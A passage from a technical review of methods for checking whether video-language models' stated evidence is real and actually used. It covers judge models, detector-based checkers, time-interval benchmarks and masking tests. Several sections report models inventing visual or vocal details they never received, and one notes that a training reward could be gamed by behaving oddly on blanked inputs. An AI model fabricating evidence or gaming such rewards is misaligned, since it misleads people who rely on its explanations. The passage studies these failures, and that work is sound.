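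Derivability and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Cui and colleagues added EviStream, a memory system for models that process a video as it arrives, to Qwen3-VL-8B. With EviStream, the model scored higher than its offline version on accuracy (43.5% versus 40.2%) and evidence recall (72.8% versus 67.3%), but lower on answer faithfulness (88.7% versus 95.7%).

The completeness figures call for some caution because it is unclear how they were calculated. For a single trace, the formulas make CC equal to ER × CR × RA, which for Ben is 2/3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/3. Multiplying the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives about 30%, far below the reported 51.4%. Good scores may cluster in the same traces, which would raise the average CC above the product of the averages. But the prompt also asks the judge to estimate directly how much of the reference logic the trace reproduces, and the published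 figure may be that estimate.

Cui and colleagues define two more ratings but publish no results for either. One, the hallucination rate, is the share of a trace's specific claims about the video that the listed evidence doesn't support. For Ben it would be 1/3, because the list doesn't support the crossed arms. Like cue precision, it penalises a real but unlisted cue as much as an invented one, so despite its name it measures agreement with the list.

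The judge scores "visual dependency" as 1 if the answer appears to require watching the video and 0 if common sense, the question or the options would be enough. This rating is an opinion about the text, since the judge isn't given the video and nobody removes anything from the video to test whether the answer changes. A model with no access to the sound could easily get a 1 for writing "his tone is flat".

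### Tracing evidence inside the model

The appendix to the StreamRecall paper describes an "evidence attribution probe", which examines something closer to the model's internal processing. The vision software divides each frame into 196 patches, and EviStream stores only seven of them. The probe tests whether those seven preserve the evidence better than seven random patches or seven evenly spaced ones. It covers 33 open-ended questions for which humans fully annotated the evidence.

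For each question, a language model chose up to four important words from the captions of the evidence. Cui and colleagues then looked for patches that the video model associated with those words, meaning its 26th layer gave at least one of them a probability above 0.0001. They measured how many of these patches each method kept. EviStream also merges some discarded patches into similar stored ones, so they counted the merged patches separately.

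| | EviStream's choice | Random | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence patches stored directly | 4.02% | 3.20% | 1.86% |
| Stored directly or by merging | 9.05% | 5.99% | 4.74% |
| Change in attention to evidence patches | +0.000795 | +0.000131 | +0.000016 |

Seven patches out of 196 is 3.57%, so EviStream's direct selection was only slightly better than chance. Most of its advantage came from merging, after which it led random selection by 3.06 points (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 5.60).

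The last row concerns attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. The team fed the model the correct answer and measured the share of attention in layer 27 that went to the evidence patches, then compared it with the share in a run that kept all 196 patches. Selecting patches with EviStream raised the share more than selecting them at random did, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

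The probe gives some evidence of which parts of the image remain in memory. It doesn't test the model's stated reasons, because it uses words from the captions and the correct answer rather than from the model's own trace. More attention to a patch also doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

### How reliable judge models are

Model judges are usually good at deciding whether a short answer is correct. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), two people checked 300 such decisions and agreed with the model 95.8% of the time (kappa 0.91), though they could see the model's decision, which may have encouraged them to agree. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) compared a text-only judge with human labels on 200 responses to video questions and found seven disagreements about content.

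Judges tend to agree less with people about individual steps, although most of the evidence comes from outside video. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a judge on 664 listed requirements for text problems. The judge and people agreed on whether the reasoning met the requirement in 89.3% of cases (a kappa of 0.76). When both pointed to a particular step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.71 for 355 steps of medical reasoning about images, but the only human rater was a medical student. In *Athena* (2025), most small open models (around seven billion parameters) were no better than random guessing at marking steps in image problems as right or wrong.

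StreamRecall's judge does a harder version of this task, and Cui and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. Their prompt for the judge also includes whether the model's answer was correct. This could have raised the scores for reasoning behind correct answers, but it makes the high derivability scores for wrong answers more striking, since the judge gave those scores even though its prompt marked the answers as wrong.

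Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJudge*, found that judges given the footage evaluated answers about videos better than text-only judges, and that letting judges reason at length didn't improve them. But a judge given the evidence can still grade badly. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that failed to penalise false claims about an image, even when they correctly answered direct questions about the same detail. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, trained a weak judge to understand videos better and found that this alone didn't make it reliable. Adding more judges doesn't always help either, because unreliable ones add noise to the verdict.

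Persuasive writing is a particular problem when judges review explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion. A judge might therefore accept Ben's crossed arms because they fit the story, even when it is given the clip.

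Narrower questions seem to make judges more consistent. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (2026) found a single overall grade unstable, so it used a model to turn each human trace into five specific criteria to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), also about audio, combined six measures into a score that had a rank correlation of 0.67 with ratings from 45 annotators, compared with 0.56 for the best single measure. One model had raised its score on one of the six measures by repeatedly listing sounds, but this did little to improve its human ratings.

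Judges of video reasoning may not be able to hear such evidence. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of 17 video judges, gives a transcript to those that can't process sound. With a transcript of Ben's clip, a judge could confirm that he said "that's great", but not that his voice was flat.

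## Checking cited cues in the video itself

A judge that has only a list of evidence can't tell that Ben's crossed arms (e3) are invented and his pause is real. Checking that requires the video. Some researchers run detection software on the footage to check what the model wrote. Others require the model to say when or where its evidence appears, then compare its answer with the times and places that human annotators marked.

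### Running detectors on the footage

Rahman and colleagues built a four-stage checker. A text parser first extracts the objects, actions, times and spatial relations that each step mentions. A program then finds the frames the step refers to. An object detector, a tracker and an action-recognition model process those frames, and the checker labels the step supported, unsupported or unverifiable.

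Each stage can introduce errors. On 200 annotated steps, 91% of the details the parser extracted were correct, but it missed 16% of the details it should have found. The detector can recognize only 80 kinds of object, and the action model only 400 actions. On average, the checker could not verify 14.2% of steps, mostly because the claim was abstract or something blocked the view.

Two scores summarise the labels. The Step Grounding Rate (SGR) averages the share of verified claims in each step, and the Hallucination Rate (HR) is the share of steps with at least one unsupported claim. For $N$ steps $r_1, \dots, r_N$:

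$$\text{SGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{verified claims in } r_i}{\text{all claims in } r_i} \qquad \text{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[r_i \text{ has an unsupported claim}\right]$$

By default, SGR leaves out unverifiable steps. Applying the same rule to both scores gives these results for Ben, assuming that the software can recognise a lowered gaze:

| Step | Visual check only | With an audio check |
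|---|---|---|
| e1: Ben looks at the floor | Supported | Supported |
| e2: his tone is flat | Unverifiable | Supported |
| e3: he crosses his arms | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| e4: such signs suggest disappointment | Unverifiable | Unverifiable |
| **SGR** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **HR** | **1/2** | **1/3** |

The trace is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from what the checker can detect. If unverifiable steps counted as failures, the visual-only SGR would be 1/4. Rahman and colleagues found that such choices hardly changed the models' ranking, but few of their steps were unverifiable. Only 44% of the human steps in Social Genome cite a visual cue, so a visual checker would be of little use for most steps in a similar trace.

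The scores also depend on how a model divides its reasoning. If it puts the lowered gaze and the crossed arms in one step, that step scores 1/2. With the audio check included, combining the two cues raises SGR from 2/3 to 3/4 and HR from 1/3 to 1/2. A model could also get a perfect SGR by stating only the obvious, such as that two people are talking.

### How well the checker works

Rahman and colleagues measured 86% agreement between the checker and people. They also altered the models' traces by swapping objects, reversing spatial relations and changing the order of events. These changes lowered GPT-4V's SGR from 68.3% to 29.4%, so the checker clearly responds to the claims in a trace. Random but grammatical reasoning scored about 18%, and traces from two human experts scored 91.4%, though on only 25 examples.

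The checker can also catch a false reason behind a correct answer. In one example, a model correctly answered "Red" but wrote that a person was crossing the street when the person was only walking. Two of its three steps were supported, which gives an SGR of 0.67.

However, the published scores don't quite fit the formulas. If every claim were either verified or unsupported, HR could never be lower than 1 − SGR, because one unsupported claim is enough to count against a whole step. Yet HR is lower for every model on every benchmark. On STAR, a set of questions about short clips, GPT-4o has an SGR of 71.8%, so its HR should be at least 28.2%, but it is 16.2%. Most likely, some steps mix checkable and uncheckable claims, and the uncheckable ones lower SGR without raising HR. If so, SGR depends partly on how concretely a model writes.

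Absolute scores also varied by about eight points depending on the detection software, but the ranking of models was more stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between versions.

### Does grounding predict performance on unfamiliar data?

Rahman and colleagues' main claim is that SGR predicts how well a model performs on unfamiliar material, such as buildings or recipes that don't appear in the original test. They report a correlation of 0.83, or 0.68 after controlling for accuracy, and call the relationship a "behavioral law".

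The evidence is much weaker than that name suggests. The correlation uses 24 data points, but they are not independent because they come from only eight models, each tested on the same three benchmarks. None of the models is newer than 2024.

SGR is also hard to separate from general ability in these results. It ranks the eight models in the same order as accuracy does on all three benchmarks. Calculated from the published tables, the correlation between SGR and the size of the drop on unfamiliar data is 0.94 to 0.99 within each benchmark, though the paper's text gives 0.81 to 0.85. The correlation for ordinary accuracy is 0.92 to 0.98, so accuracy alone predicts the drops almost as well.

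Some statements in the text also conflict with the tables:

- The paper says that accuracy is always higher than SGR. On TEACh, a benchmark of household tasks, six of the eight models have a higher SGR than accuracy.
- The paper says that when two models are within one point in accuracy, the one with the higher SGR loses less on unfamiliar data. Video-LLaVA and InternVL2-7B are that close on all three benchmarks. InternVL2-7B has the higher SGR each time, but it loses 0.3 to 0.5 points *more*.

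The checker is still useful for finding false claims. The correlation is only weak evidence that better-grounded reasoning makes a model generalise better, since stronger models may do both well.

### Asking the model for a time interval

A checker has to work out which moment in the video a step of the explanation refers to. Researchers can avoid this by having the model state the moment. They then need human annotations to compare it with, so this method measures whether the model and the annotators agree about where the evidence is.

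NExT-GQA, which *Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2023) introduced, made this kind of test widely known. Thirty annotators marked the moments needed to answer 8,911 questions about everyday videos. The marked segments last about seven seconds in videos of about 40 seconds. For a predicted interval $P$ and an annotated interval $T$, the benchmark uses two overlap scores, "intersection over union" and "intersection over prediction":

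$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|} \qquad \text{IoP} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P|}$$

Suppose Ben's flat voice lasts from second 12 to second 16. A model that cites seconds 14 to 20 overlaps with it for two seconds, so its IoU is 2/8, or 1/4, and its IoP is 2/6. A model that cites only seconds 13 to 14 gets the same IoU but an IoP of 1. NExT-GQA favours IoP because one well-chosen moment can be enough to justify an answer.

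Its main score, Acc@GQA, counts a question only if the answer is correct and IoP is at least 0.5. FrozenBiLM, the most accurate model at answering, got 69% of answers right but had an Acc@GQA of only 16%. People scored 93% and 82%. The paper's introduction describes the 16% as the share of the model's correct answers that were grounded, but by the paper's definition it is a share of all questions. About 23% of the correct answers were grounded.

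Researchers inferred intervals from these older models' attention weights because the models didn't state any, so some of the poor results may come from that method. Newer models do better, but not nearly as well as people. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports an Acc@GQA of 32.1%, and *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) still uses Acc@GQA as its primary measure.

### Intervals with descriptions in EG-VQA

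*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a short description with each interval, because the interval alone doesn't show what the model saw there. The benchmark has 11,838 open-ended questions about 2,067 videos. GPT-4o wrote the questions, answers and evidence from existing timestamped captions, which annotators had corrected. Two other models screened the results, and people settled cases where the two disagreed. In a later audit of 1,000 questions, people kept 95.6%, some after small corrections.

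The main score, EG-F1, pairs each piece of the model's evidence with at most one piece of reference evidence. A pair counts only if the intervals have an IoU of at least $\alpha$ and the descriptions have a cosine similarity of at least $\beta$. With $M$ matched pairs, $p$ pieces of predicted evidence and $g$ pieces of reference evidence:

$$\text{EG-F1} = \frac{2M}{p + g}$$

For Ben, suppose e1 overlaps well with h1 in time, while e2 spans seconds 14 to 20 and has an IoU of 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.3$, e2 fails to match even though its description is right. Only one of three cues matches, so EG-F1 is 2/6, or 1/3, compared with 2/3 for matching by text alone.

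The table shows results in percent. "Time only" ignores the descriptions and averages over four IoU thresholds. The last three columns give $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in brackets. Answer accuracy gives half credit for partly correct answers.

| | Answer accuracy | Time only | EG-F1 (0.3, 0.5) | EG-F1 (0.3, 0.75) | EG-F1 (0.5, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.0 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 47.7 | 36.7 |
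| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.0 | 32.8 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| EG-Reasoner | 42.7 | 37.9 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 17.0 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The models are clearly worse than people at locating evidence, but the strictest scores exaggerate the problem. People's score fell from 84.6% to 47.7% when only the text threshold changed, and they are unlikely to have misdescribed nearly half of the events they had located. Many of their descriptions were probably correct but worded differently from the captions. Huang and colleagues' headline figure, the average of the three EG-F1 scores, therefore depends heavily on wording.

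The reference intervals are also coarse, averaging 34 seconds in videos of about three minutes. That may be fine for a cooking step, but a glance at the floor could fall anywhere in such an interval.

Huang and colleagues also report a Grounded Answer Score, which multiplies each question's answer score (0, 0.5 or 1) by a version of EG-F1 that gives partial credit. To do well, a model must therefore give good answers and good evidence on the same questions. People score 33.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna scores 6.8.

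### Pointing to objects

Timestamps can't show which of two people a model was looking at. In *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask models for the relevant time segments and for masks, which outline the relevant objects and follow them from frame to frame. Human annotators drew most of the reference masks at six frames per second, and other reviewers checked them.

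The masks cover the objects that lead to the answer, which may differ from the answer itself. For the question "Why did the person fall down?", the evidence is the person and the ladder from 8.6 to 11 seconds.

In the main version of the test, with 2,706 questions, models have to produce all of this themselves. The mask score, J&F, averages how well the areas overlap and how well their outlines match. General-purpose models can't draw tracked masks, so they describe the objects in words and another model, UniPixel-3B, draws the masks.

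| Model | Answer accuracy | Time (mean IoU) | Masks (J&F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.6 | 38.4 | 41.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 82.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9 | 33.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.2 | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| UniPixel-7B | 75.0 | 1.4 | 40.3 |
| UniPixel-7B, trained on evidence | 76.0 | 21.1 | 54.1 |

Model size mattered less than generation. Qwen3-VL-4B did better than the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B in every column.

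The mask scores of general-purpose models are hard to interpret because they also depend on UniPixel-3B, which draws the masks from the models' object descriptions. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 samples. The mask score was 44.7 with descriptions written by people and 25.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They conclude that the main problem is that general-purpose models fail to identify the right objects. But the score was far from perfect even with the human descriptions, so errors in UniPixel-3B's drawing also lower the scores a lot.

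A multiple-choice version avoids the drawing problem by having models choose one of four time segments and one of four outlined objects. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on each choice. Although Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI o3 answered about the same share of questions correctly (80.4% and 81.2%), Gemini was much better at choosing the time (78.8% vs. 50.7%), and o3 was much better at choosing the object (84.3% vs. 36.3%).

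Wang and colleagues also checked whether the annotated objects matter. On 200 questions, pixelating those objects lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 81.3% to 61.1%, while pixelating other regions lowered it to 76.4%. This supports the annotations, but it doesn't test the evidence that the model cited.

### Training models to cite times and places

Models can learn to include this evidence in their reasoning. In *Open-o3-Video*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write an object's name, the coordinates of a box around it and a timestamp whenever it cites the object. They first trained the model on about 30,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, the right format, and accurate times and boxes.

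For examples with annotated timestamps, the reward for each time the model cites depends on its distance $\Delta t$ from the nearest annotated one:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta t^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The value of $\sigma$ shrinks during training, so a rough guess earns more early on than it does later. A timestamp that is two seconds off earns 0.61 when $\sigma$ is 2 seconds, but only 0.14 when it is 1 second. The model earns a reward for boxing an object only if the timestamp is close enough.

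On V-STAR, a benchmark with questions about what happened, when and where, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 61.0%. The overlap scores improved less, from 15.4% to 24.5% for times and from 17.0% to 25.4% for boxes. When the question about place came before the one about time, the box score reached only 6.0%. Readers can therefore check the trained model's evidence, but much of it still marks the wrong time or area. Gains on three general video benchmarks were only 1.1 to 1.4 points.

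Most of the improvement on V-STAR did not require examples that combine times and boxes. The average of the three kinds of score rose from 19.3 to 28.3 without such examples and to 33.7 with them.

Huang and colleagues' EG-Reasoner, which starts from the same base model, shows more clearly what the evidence reward adds. Reinforcement learning without that reward raised answer accuracy from 28.0% to 36.2%, but average EG-F1 only from 3.3% to 4.2%. With the reward, accuracy reached 42.7% and EG-F1 12.3%. In another model, VideoChat-R1-7B, training without the evidence reward raised accuracy by eight points while EG-F1 fell from 7.7% to 6.5%, so answers can evidently improve without the evidence improving.

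EG-Reasoner's training reward included EG-F1, so the model may have partly learned to write like the reference captions. But without further training, it also scored 23.3% Acc@GQA on NExT-GQA, compared with 11.1% for the base model. That score doesn't depend on wording, so at least some of the improvement was in finding the right moment.

### The right place with the wrong reading

A model can cite the right interval and still misread what happens in it. If it correctly cites seconds 12 to 16 but writes that Ben's voice is warm, its IoU is 1 even though the cue is false. EG-F1 is meant to catch this by comparing the descriptions, but encoders often give opposite descriptions high similarity scores. EG-Reasoner was trained using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same encoder Social Genome used. Masks have a similar limitation, because an accurate outline of Ben fits both "he looks at the floor" and "he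 crosses his arms".

A correct interval also doesn't show that the model used it to answer. The question may describe the moment, as in "How does Ben feel when Ana tells him about the job?" A model could answer from the text and then find the matching scene. Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice test asks for the answer, the time and the object separately, so a model could pass all three parts without connecting them.

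The NExT-GQA results suggest that this separation is real, at least in older models. If finding the right moment helped a model to answer, the model should be right much more often on questions where it found that moment. Calculations from the published figures show that VGT, one of the models tested, answered 52% of those questions correctly, compared with 51% of all questions. For SeViLA, which picks out key frames, the figures were 72% and 68%.

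Meng and colleagues tested more directly whether their model uses the moments it cites, by removing the two frames closest to each cited timestamp. Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 66.0%, compared with 68.0% when they removed the same number of random frames. The test had 150 questions, so the model got four fewer right without the cited frames and one fewer without the random frames. That difference of three questions could easily be chance. Neighbouring frames may also have shown the same evidence, which would hide a real effect.

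### Checking vocal claims

None of these methods can establish that Ben's voice was flat, because the detectors process images, the masks outline visible objects, and the time intervals only mark which part of the video to listen to.

Some vocal claims are easy to check in principle, because software can measure pitch, loudness and speaking rate. To test "his tone is flat", a program could measure how much Ben's pitch varies when he says "that's great" and compare this with his speech elsewhere in the clip. If his pitch usually varied by 35 hertz but by only 10 on those words, the claim would have good support. The comparison matters because some people always speak in a fairly even tone. However, a short clip may not contain enough of his other speech, and music or overlapping voices could spoil the measurement.

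Researchers can already turn such measurements into words. *VowelPrompt* (2026) measures the pitch, loudness and length of individual vowels and converts the results into phrases such as "high pitch" or "low volume". *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, 2026) derives six descriptors, including energy, pitch and voice quality, from a standard set of acoustic measurements. Both papers give the descriptions to a model as extra evidence for recognising emotions, but neither uses them to check a model's claims.

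*EmotionThinker* (2026) comes closest to checking cited cues against the recording itself. It trains a reward model to grade explanations of emotion in speech. One criterion is "factual alignment" with labels for pitch, energy, speed, intonation and stressed words. Another is how well the explanation connects these cues to the emotion, whether or not the cues are correct. Unlike many of the other scores, these criteria separate whether a cue is present from whether it supports the conclusion. However, the labels are broad, and the material is speech recordings, not videos of people interacting. The prompt used to generate the reward model's training examples includes the labels and an instruction to "suppose" the model has listened to the audio. The reward model therefore learns to compare explanations with labels, and any mistakes in the labels carry over into its grades.

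Other work tests whether models respond to sound at all. *DEAF* (2026) uses sentences whose words and tone convey different emotions, and *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) alters the intonation of sincere remarks to see whether models mistake them for sarcasm. Both test the model's judgment without checking whether the vocal cues in its explanation are accurate.

The evidence on checking vocal claims is therefore very limited. None of these five studies takes a vocal claim from a model's explanation of a video, measures the voice at that moment and labels the claim as supported or unsupported. Claims that a voice sounds "cold" or "sarcastic" would be even harder to check, because no single measurement corresponds to them. A speech-emotion model could provide a second check, but it might make the same mistake as the model being checked.

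## Removing or altering the evidence to test whether it mattered

Checking the video can confirm that Ben's voice is flat, but it can't show whether the model relied on his voice or guessed, as LongVA did without any sound. To find out, researchers have to change the evidence, run the model again and compare the outputs.

Suppose a researcher mutes Ben's clip. In the original run, the model wrote that his tone was flat and answered "disappointed". The muted run has four possible outcomes:

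| | Answer stays "disappointed" | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about tone stays | Neither the claim nor the answer needed the sound. | The answer needed something in the soundtrack, but the claim did not. The model may have missed Ben's words, not his tone. |
| Claim about tone goes | The claim needed the sound. The answer did not, either because other cues were enough or because the claim played no part in it. | Both needed the soundtrack. This fits an answer based on his tone, but muting also removed everything that he and Ana said. |

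If the model makes the same claim and gives the same answer after the video is muted, it can do without the sound, but it may still have used the sound in the first run. For example, it may have relied on the flat voice in the first run and guessed from Ben's face in the second.

Models' answers also vary from one run to the next. If this one calls Ben disappointed in nine out of ten runs with sound, a single "pleased" after muting is weak evidence that the sound mattered, so both versions of the clip need several runs.

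### Questions about masked footage

MEP-Bench, the emotion benchmark of Han and colleagues, applies this idea to individual claims. It measures cue recall on 300 clips chosen because they contain many cues. Han and colleagues also blank out a clip's picture or sound and ask whether a cue from the missing part, such as a frown, is present. The correct answer is always "no". There are 500 of these questions for each modality, all about clips whose sound and picture are closely related, so the remaining part strongly suggests the missing cue.

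| Model | Cue recall (%) | Correct on masked video (%) | Correct on masked audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectGPT | 49.1 | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned | 53.0 | 57.0 | 33.8 |
| AffectGPT-R1 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 30.0 |
| HumanOmni-V2 | 80.2 | 48.4 | 37.6 |
| Han and colleagues' baseline | 58.0 | 59.2 | 33.0 |
| OPPO | 70.4 | 76.4 | 50.6 |

HumanOmni-V2 recalled 80% of the human cues, but it rejected only 48% of the claims about masked video and 38% of those about masked audio. Its recall can't be compared with the other models' because its training data included the dataset MEP-Bench takes its clips from. The gap between its recall and its rejection rates still shows that the model had learned what a good description of such clips contains, but not how to detect missing evidence.

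AffectGPT-R1's answers sometimes showed that a claim about the sound came from the visuals. When asked whether a masked soundtrack contained a hint of crying, the model said yes and referred to the woman's expression and body language in the video.

Because "no" is always correct, these scores also reflect how readily a model says yes or no, whatever the question. A model that always said "no" would score 100%, and one that answered at random would score about 50%. With 500 questions, the random model's score would rarely be more than four or five points from 50%. AffectGPT's 26% on masked audio therefore shows a strong tendency to say "yes". It may have inferred the sounds from the picture, or it may simply agree with most questions.

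The same ambiguity affects OPPO, the model that did best. It answered "yes" to about 24% of the questions about masked video. If it answered "yes" to 90% of the same questions when the footage was intact and showed the cue, it would clearly be responding to the picture. A rate of 24% there too would mean that it merely tended to answer "no". Han and colleagues report no results for intact footage, so their scores can't distinguish these possibilities. In the four examples they print, OPPO's entire answer is "No", while AffectGPT-R1 explains its answers.

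It is also unclear whether every cue was in the original clip. One question is whether an angry girl opens her mouth wide, but Han and colleagues describe her real expression as restrained and neutral. If her mouth stayed closed, "no" would be correct with or without the mask, and the question would test whether the model makes a false claim, not whether its answer depends on the picture.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline when an image was blank or didn't match the question. They used mostly still images, with some video frames. They also counted how often the models declined when the image was valid, which is the kind of control that MEP-Bench lacks. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate at which models answered as if the evidence were there fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But when they trained one model four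 times with different random seeds, it wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions about valid images.

Their results also suggest that a blank input is an easy test. After training, the models no longer invented content for blank images, so a benchmark that used only blank images would have shown no errors. The remaining errors occurred mostly when the correct image was replaced with another of the same kind, such as a different chest X-ray.

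### Training a model to depend on its evidence

Han and colleagues' training method, also called OPPO, is meant to make a model's claims depend on the right modality. It gives the model the reward described earlier for each reference cue that its reasoning covers. It also compares the model's predictions for the full input with its predictions when 70% of the picture or sound is blanked out.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. OPPO finds the clauses that match a visual or vocal cue and looks at the tokens in them. For each token, it measures how far the probabilities with the full input, $p_t$, differ from those with the masked input, $p_t^m$. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

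$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_t^m) = \sum_w p_t(w)\,\ln\frac{p_t(w)}{p_t^m(w)}$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens $w$ and is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the model is finishing the sentence "his tone is…" and the only options are "flat" and "warm". With sound, it gives "flat" a probability of 0.8. If that drops only to 0.7 with the sound masked, the divergence is 0.03, which suggests that the model hardly relied on the voice. If it drops to 0.1, the divergence is 1.36, and training rewards larger divergences.

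The baseline started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and earned rewards only for correct answers and the right format. OPPO beat it on all three measures. Han and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the parts:

| Training | Cue recall (%) | Masked video (%) | Masked audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.0 | 59.2 | 33.0 |
| Baseline + reward for citing cues | 62.6 | 64.8 | 39.4 |
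| The same + masking comparison on every token | 60.6 | 65.2 | 34.8 |
| The same + masking comparison on cue tokens only (OPPO) | 70.4 | 76.4 | 50.6 |

Rewarding citations alone produced about a third of the total improvement in each column. Raising that reward's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 increased recall from 59.2% to 62.6% and accuracy on masked video from 61.2% to 64.8%, but accuracy on masked audio stayed at about 39%. The masking comparison appears to be responsible for most of the gain, though the study has no version that uses it without the citation reward.

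A model can cite more cues while depending on them less. Raising OPPO's similarity threshold for matching clauses to cues from 0.5 to 0.6 increased recall from 70.4% to 72.5%, but lowered accuracy on masked video from 76.4% to 68.0% and on masked audio from 50.6% to 46.6%. Han and colleagues suggest that the stricter threshold encourages closer matches but leaves fewer tokens for the masking comparison to act on.

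The comparison rewards any difference between the two sets of predictions, whether or not the claim is true. A model that wrote "warm" when given Ben's flat voice and "flat" when given no audio would score well. A model could also increase the difference by behaving strangely whenever part of its input is blank. Han and colleagues acknowledge a version of this second problem, but argue that the same network handles both inputs, so distorting its behaviour on one would damage the other. That makes the shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the test questions also use blanked inputs.

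### Removing or swapping the sound or picture

Other studies remove a whole modality and look at the answers. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, used 658 clips in which a visible object makes the sound, such as a ringing church bell. They asked four models, all now old, what each clip shows and what it sounds like. The models chose each answer from a list of labels.

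Replacing the soundtrack with silence lowered accuracy on the visual question by only one to five points. On the question about sound, Qwen2.5-Omni still scored 46.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 59.2%. When every frame was black instead, all the models except PandaGPT still did well on the visual question by using the sound.

These scores partly reflect the choice of clips. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni and then human reviewers to keep only clips in which the sound and picture agree, so a picture of a bell is an excellent clue to the sound. They also call the question about a silent clip "ill-posed", since none of the sound labels can be right.

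They learned more by swapping in the sound of a different event, such as a dog barking instead of the church bell ringing. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT did as well as before on the visual question, but their accuracy on the question about sound fell to between 1% and 4%. Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 lost roughly 15 to 25 points on the two questions but still often gave the right answer. In the silent test, both Gemini and Qwen had seemed able to guess sounds from the pictures. The swap showed that Gemini still guessed this way when there was a soundtrack, while Qwen used the soundtrack at least some of the time.

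Huang and colleagues did the same with whole videos in EG-VQA, their benchmark of open-ended questions. They gave two models only the question, then the question with an unrelated video:

| Model and measure | Full video | Question only | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer accuracy (%) | 28.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| EG-Reasoner, answer accuracy (%) | 42.7 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average EG-F1 (%) | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
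| EG-Reasoner, average EG-F1 (%) | 12.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Most of the correct answers depended on the video. Accuracy was lower with an unrelated video than with none, which suggests that the models used the video even when it was misleading. Training raised EG-Reasoner's accuracy by 14.7 points with the video and by 5.2 points without it, so up to about a third of the gain may come from better guesses about which answers are likely in this dataset.

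These runs can't show that the answers depended on the evidence the models cited. The low EG-F1 scores without the right video are almost inevitable, because a model can't determine when an event happens in a video it hasn't received. An EG-Reasoner answer could depend heavily on one moment while the trace cites another.

### Descriptions of images that were never there

The way researchers remove the input can change the result. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about still images without attaching the images or mentioning that they were missing. They might ask, for example, what kind of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included the extra instructions that benchmarks commonly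 add, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these invented descriptions and those of real images. A fluent, specific description is therefore poor evidence that the model used any visual input. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of several missing medical images, and it named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result.

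They also measured how much benchmark accuracy survives without the images:

$$\text{Mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the images}}{\text{accuracy with the images}}$$

Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. Two, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, use video, and the other four use still images. The *Video-Index* figures for Video-MME given earlier work out to 0.81. On EG-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 0.16 and EG-Reasoner scores 0.23.

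Part of that difference comes from the question format. Random guessing gets 25% on a four-option test, so a model that normally scores 70.2% would have a mirage score of 0.36 even if it learned nothing from the text. Guesses are much less likely to be right on open-ended questions.

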